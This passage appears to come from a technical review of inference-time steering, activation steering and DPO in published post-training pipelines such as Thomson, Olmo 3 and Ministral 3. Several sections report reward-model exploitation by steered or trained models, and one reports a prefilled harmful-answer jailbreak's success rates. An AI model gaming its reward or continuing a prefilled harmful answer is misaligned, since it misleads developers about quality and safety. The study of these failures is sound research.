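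*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that search worked well on some tasks and poorly on others. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, best-of-64 sampling raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 84.0% to 92.8%. Lin and Zhang also attacked the model by writing the opening of a harmful answer for it to continue. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time without steering and 34.3% with best-of-64. The 64 samples may have contained no safe continuations, or the reward model may not have ranked them highest.

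Lin and Zhang use the reward model's gradient to choose a token that should raise the reward and insert it where the frozen model is uncertain, so that they don't have to rely on samples that happen to score well. Like token-wise guidance, this can produce text that the frozen model would rarely write, and the scorer may be unreliable on such text.

Trained models, like steered ones, depend on their starting point. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning view 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user gives the left-leaning answer a reward of 1 and the neutral answer a reward of 2. With β at 1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty still gives the left-leaning answer 77% of the time, whether a developer reaches that policy by training or by steering.

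Exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 lowers this figure to 31%. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that if rewards must stay between 0 and a fixed maximum, the user does best by giving the maximum to every answer above a certain quality and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold varies by prompt, and they estimate it from samples of the frozen model's answers. A higher maximum moves the model further from its original behaviour but gives it more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

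### Heavier search and scoring errors

More candidates give a system more chances to find a good answer, but also more chances to find a bad answer that the reward model overrates. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, derive a limit on how far a steered model's true reward can fall below the best possible. One part of it depends on how well the frozen model covers the best answers. Another part limits the damage from scoring errors:

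average scoring error on selected answers ≤ √(1 + χ²) · ε

Here ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the frozen model's ordinary answers. The χ² divergence measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers, and it is zero without selection.

For best-of-N sampling with no tied scores, √(1 + χ²) works out at N/√(2N − 1). The next table compares this multiplier with the expected score of the selected answer, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution:

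| Candidates | Largest possible average error | Expected score above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 ε | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 ε | 1.0 standard deviations |
| 16 | 2.9 ε | 1.8 standard deviations |
| 64 | 5.7 ε | 2.3 standard deviations |

Going from 16 to 64 candidates doubles the maximum possible error but raises the score by only about half a standard deviation. A good reward model's error may be far below this maximum, but the increase in possible error explains why extra search can eventually make answers worse, as Gao and colleagues found when they optimised against a proxy reward.

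Hsu and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution depends on how the scores are distributed. When high scores are rare, a cautious rule passes over good candidates, and best-of-N, which always takes the top-scoring answer, does well. When many answers score close to the maximum, which they call a heavy tail, small scoring errors can determine which answer is chosen. Weighting answers in proportion to their scores is then safer than best-of-N.

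Best-of-Tails estimates the shape of the reward distribution from each prompt's candidate responses and adjusts its selection rule accordingly. It improved on fixed rules in tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across a range of language models and reward models.

Steering also works better with a more accurate scorer. When Han and colleagues increased the value function's training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, its squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.68 and the steered model's reward rose from 0.29 to 0.41. The value function had been trained to predict this same reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much the answers themselves improved.

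### Steering without access to the weights

Steering is most clearly useful when the developer can't train the model. In 2024, OpenAI's API returned GPT-3.5's five most likely next tokens with their probabilities. Han and colleagues combined these probabilities with scores from a 1-billion-parameter value function to help GPT-3.5 use a home-search tool. The success rate rose from 17.4% to 27.9% without a worked example in the prompt, and from 62.8% to 84.5% with one. If a provider returns only text, a developer can still use best-of-N sampling.

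The value function in this experiment came from the Pythia family, which has a different vocabulary from GPT-3.5. An explicit value function can steer a model with a different vocabulary, but GenARM and tuned–reference pairs normally need a shared one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues therefore used only GPT-2 models in their first two tasks.

A developer can also change the strength of steering at any time. Han and colleagues trained one value function to favour short answers and another to favour formal language. Raising the strength made answers steadily shorter or more formal, while PPO would have needed a new training run for each setting. One guide can also steer several models, as the Tulu 2 experiment showed.

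### Activation steering

Another way to steer a model is to change its hidden states directly. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which researchers run the model on contrasting prompts, such as truthful and deceptive ones, and take the average difference between the hidden states. Adding this difference, called the steering vector, to the hidden states during generation pushes the model towards one side of the contrast. This method adds almost no computation per token and needs no second language model.

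There is a simple connection to DPO. *MetaSteer* (2026) considers two possible next tokens after the same prompt. The gap between their log-probabilities is

log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) = ⟨h(x), e₊ − e₋⟩

where h(x) is the final hidden state and e₊ and e₋ are the output vectors of the two tokens. Moving the hidden state along e₊ − e₋ is therefore the most direct way to favour the chosen token. *MetaSteer* approximates DPO as a shift of this kind, but the argument covers only one pair of tokens and small changes.

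Results on activation steering are mixed. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines beat steering with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break hidden states down into separate features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which chooses the steering strength for each feature individually, responds that sparse autoencoders can do better than simple baselines. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), a method that imitates a prompt's effect on the hidden states set new records on AxBench for two Gemma 2 models, beating prompting and several LoRA variants, including one trained on preferences. AxBench measures whether a model can work a given concept into a coherent and relevant answer, which is much narrower than general helpfulness.

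Steering vectors can also fail when the task changes. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors for different traits. Many lost much of their effect when the researchers used them to generate summaries and emails. Combining up to four at once weakened the traits and made the text less coherent.

In *Pref-CTRL*, Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) compared DPO directly with steering a frozen model. They trained a small value function on the frozen model's hidden states. At each token, the method follows the value function's gradient for up to 100 small steps to find a change in the hidden state that should raise the reward. The researchers trained the DPO baseline themselves with LoRA. The table shows how often three judges preferred each model's answer to the answer people had preferred in the dataset, with DPO before the slash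 and the steered model after it. SHP is a collection of Reddit answers.

| Model and dataset | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 71.8% / 73.5% | 70.7% / 70.0% | 56.3% / 53.7% |
| Hermes-3-8B, SHP | 83.5% / 80.4% | 79.1% / 76.4% | 65.8% / 61.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 85.1% / 82.9% | 89.0% / 85.6% | 81.2% / 74.6% |
| Hermes-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 86.8% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 84.3% | 75.8% / 73.6% |

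DPO beat the steered models in ten of the twelve comparisons, usually by a few points. On HH-RLHF, the steered models scored slightly higher than DPO on the reward model that had supplied the value function's training labels, but the judges mostly preferred DPO. Steering may therefore have exploited the reward model a little. Steering more strongly, with larger or more gradient steps, lowered even the reward.

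Image and video generators provide some evidence about which kinds of training a steering vector can replace. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) fitted steering vectors to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning on these models. On one of them, Wan2.1, the vectors achieved 111.9% of the original improvement in reward, compared with 69.7% for a LoRA of the same size. On another, SD3.5-M, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train only the vectors, and 25 human raters showed no significant preference between the resulting images and those of fully tuned models. The vectors did not fully reproduce the effect of supervised fine-tuning that had taught a model to draw a subject it couldn't draw before.

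## Which methods developers use, according to their published reports

In 2026, Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and news databases, combined DPO, reinforcement learning and a form of steering in one model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company adapted Qwen3.5-397B, an open model already trained to follow instructions, to legal, tax and news work. The company pretrained the model further on specialist text, then ran two stages of DPO followed by two of reinforcement learning.

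### DPO as preparation in Thomson

Chen and colleagues used DPO first because it could teach some things, such as output formats and the model's identity, more cheaply than reinforcement learning. Many developers would use supervised fine-tuning here. Chen and colleagues left it out as a separate stage because it quickly damaged the model's general abilities, and put a small amount of imitation into the DPO loss instead:

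loss = −log σ(β · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]) + α · imitation loss on y⁺

Here h is the average of log(π/π_ref) per token, so an answer doesn't score higher just for being longer. The imitation term raises the probability of the chosen answer, which counteracts the tendency of both answers to become less probable under DPO. The researchers set α high for data with one correct answer or a strict format, and low or at zero for pairs that reflected a preference about style.

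The first DPO stage used a broad mixture of data. To choose the proportions, the developers tried many mixtures on a smaller model, then refined them on the large one. The best mixture for the small model would have done worse on the large model than one chosen by hand. In internal tests, this stage improved multilingual ability by 9.1% and reasoning by 5.1%, but lowered coding by 2.9% and writing by 3.3%.

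The second stage prepared the model to do research with search tools. The researchers recorded complete research runs, went back to individual decisions and had several models continue from the same point. In some of the resulting pairs, the chosen continuation called a search tool and the rejected one answered without searching. Reports written without a search typically cited seven invented web addresses. In pairs about planning, the chosen continuation was the one from the stronger model. For summaries and reports, a language model checked the claims against the sources, and the continuation with the better score was chosen.

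Chen and colleagues tested whether DPO had prepared the model for reinforcement learning by measuring reward@k, the average reward of the best of k answers to a prompt. Training can raise reward@1, the ordinary average, while making the model a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0.4, and after training every answer receives 0.6. Reward@1 rises from 0.52 to 0.60, but reward@8 falls from 0.90 to 0.60, leaving no excellent answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

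This didn't happen with Thomson. On tasks held out from DPO, reward@k was higher after the two DPO stages at every k tested, including 1, in all four groups of tasks, and it kept rising with k. DPO produced a better starting point for reinforcement learning, but the test compares models before that training, so it can't show how much of the advantage would have remained afterwards. The smaller Thomson model had only the first DPO stage, but it also differs in size and starting model, so comparing the two models wouldn't isolate the effect of the second stage.

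The two DPO stages took about 1,000 of the 87,842 GPU-hours counted for training the large model, while reinforcement learning took about 50,500. The DPO figure excludes the compute used to generate and judge the preference pairs, but the reinforcement learning figure includes the compute used by the judges.

### Rewards and steering in Thomson

Chen and colleagues used GSPO for reinforcement learning, a relative of GRPO that also needs no value network. Programs supplied some of the rewards, for example by checking whether a cited source exists. A language model graded the qualities that a program can't check, using rubrics that legal experts helped write. Rubrics for tasks such as drafting had four to six criteria, each scored from 1 to 7, and the reward was based on the geometric mean. This makes it hard for a model to offset one serious weakness with high scores elsewhere. Scores of 7,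 7, 7 and 1, for example, have a geometric mean of 4.3 but an ordinary average of 5.5.

A judge of this kind can give the same answer different scores, so the researchers had each judge score the same answers several times. If repeated scores for one answer varied about as much as scores for different answers, they changed the judge or its instructions. This check helped predict which rewards would improve during training, although it can't show whether a consistent judge agrees with experts.

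Thomson also includes a permanent form of activation steering. Early in development, the researchers compared the model's hidden states on politically sensitive prompts with those on neutral ones. They edited the weights to reduce this difference, then used DPO to teach answers that followed a public set of principles. The model's score for agreement with those principles rose by roughly 75 points out of 100, while its general ability stayed within a point of its original level.

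Steering with learned reward models worked less well. On open-ended tasks, the reward models' scores correlated only weakly with real quality, so choosing the highest-scoring answer was close to choosing at random and recovered about 15% of the gap between an average answer and the best one available. Fusion, in which the model reads several candidates and then writes a new answer, recovered about 40%.

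Chen and colleagues also applied fusion to the original Qwen model. Across four groups of tasks, Qwen with fusion averaged 71.2, while Thomson without it averaged 71.9 at about a quarter of the cost per answer. Adding fusion to Thomson raised its score by 2.0 points. Training and inference-time methods worked best together in this comparison, but it doesn't separate the effect of DPO from that of the other training stages.

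### An ablation in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained a model with and without a DPO stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, for which Ai2 published the data, intermediate versions and final weights. The Think models, which reason at length before answering, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

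The developers used DPO here to improve reasoning rather than to match people's preferences. For every prompt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. Further fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, so the contrast between good and bad answers was useful for training.

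Programs checked the answers to maths, coding and instruction-following tasks during reinforcement learning, and a language model graded chat answers from 0 to 1. For the ablation, the researchers ran 1,000 steps of this training from the 7-billion-parameter model, once after DPO and once directly after fine-tuning:

| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench | GPQA (science) | IFEval (instructions) |
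|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| All three | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the DPO stage scored 2.2 points higher than the model trained without it. The model without DPO scored higher on only two of the ten benchmarks, by half a point or less. DPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts, which resembles Thomson's improvement in reward@k.

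The result comes from a single run of each version, and the version with DPO also had 200,000 extra prompts with answers from a much stronger model. Longer reinforcement learning might have made up some of the difference. Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps, and performance was still improving at the end.

The Instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, were trained in the same order of stages. Their DPO data included multi-turn conversations and favoured concise answers. In the 32-billion-parameter version, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 42.2% to 69.7%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8%. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 8.2% to 23.3% after DPO and to 57.9% after reinforcement learning. The last stage evidently made the model much better at maths but reversed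 some of the improvement in chat quality from DPO.

Ai2's later *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) includes fine-tuned and DPO versions of a model with a different architecture from Olmo 3. The model did better than Olmo 3 on knowledge but worse on long reasoning problems. Its developers expect that adapting the post-training data would help, which suggests that a recipe that works for one base model may need changes for another.

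### DPO before or after reinforcement learning

Developers disagree about when in training to use DPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends using it before reinforcement learning to establish tone and safety, because the model may otherwise lose politeness or a safeguard in exchange for a few more completed tasks. *Limite 1B* (2026) follows this order in a model with 1 billion parameters. Its developers trained the model on a stronger model's outputs, ran a short DPO stage, and then alternated reinforcement learning with brief fine-tuning.

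In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral trains its reasoning models with online DPO as the last stage, after reinforcement learning, to improve their conversation and bring them closer to users' preferences. An explicit reward model scores newly generated answers with the reasoning removed, so the score depends on what the user would read. Olmo 3 Instruct's chat score fell during its last stage of training, which suggests why a final round of preference training could be useful, though no one has tested both orders on the same model.

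The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of online DPO that keeps more of the reward model's information. The reward model compares two answers and gives a probability p that the first is better. If Δ is the difference between their implicit rewards, the loss for the pair is

loss = −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals p, so a probability of 55% gives a target gap Δ of only 0.2, while 95% gives 2.9. With ordinary labels, training would push the gap upwards without limit for both pairs. The method avoids one of plain DPO's theoretical problems, but it makes the policy depend on how well calibrated the reward model's probabilities are.

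Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, went through fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). The paper also reports that its developers released a version from the end of each stage.

Some pipelines have no stage called DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning followed by separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent. The last stage is RLHF, which is used to improve open-ended answers that a program can't reliably check.

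DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 2025 with GRPO and simple rules for accuracy and format, rather than a learned reward model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made this choice because it had found that a neural reward model could be exploited in large-scale training. It also gave up on process reward models, partly because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether that step is correct. DeepSeek did use reward models in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, for general requests where simple rules were not enough.

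### Closed laboratories and fine-tuning services

The leading closed laboratories disclose much less. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as stages of post-training. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 mentions human feedback and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Neither gives the loss functions, data and comparisons needed to judge whether DPO could have replaced any of these stages.

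In December 2024, OpenAI added DPO to its commercial fine-tuning service under the name preference fine-tuning, so customers can use it without building their own training system. The customer uploads prompts, each with a preferred and a non-preferred answer, and OpenAI trains the model on them. OpenAI suggested it for tasks where tone and style matter. The service is evidence of demand for a method that needs only pairs of answers, but it isn't evidence of how OpenAI trains its own models.

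### Why a developer's choice is weak evidence

These pipelines show that a method worked for one team, which may have chosen it for reasons other than quality. For its earlier models, Ai2 used a language model to pick the better answers from a varied pool of models. For Olmo 3 Think, too few open models had published reasoning to form such a pool, so Ettinger and colleagues paired a strong model with a weak one. They also reused the 7-billion-parameter model's mixture of reinforcement learning data for the 32-billion-parameter model because they lacked the time and computing power to develop a new one.

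The name of a training stage can also be a poor guide to the kind of reward it uses. Online DPO at Mistral relies on an explicit reward model, while the reinforcement learning in Thomson and Olmo 3 relies largely on programs and on general language models given a rubric. Counting the developers that use DPO is therefore a poor way to tell whether they prefer implicit rewards to explicit ones. Olmo 3's ablation is more informative because it removes the DPO stage, but it doesn't compare DPO with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs.
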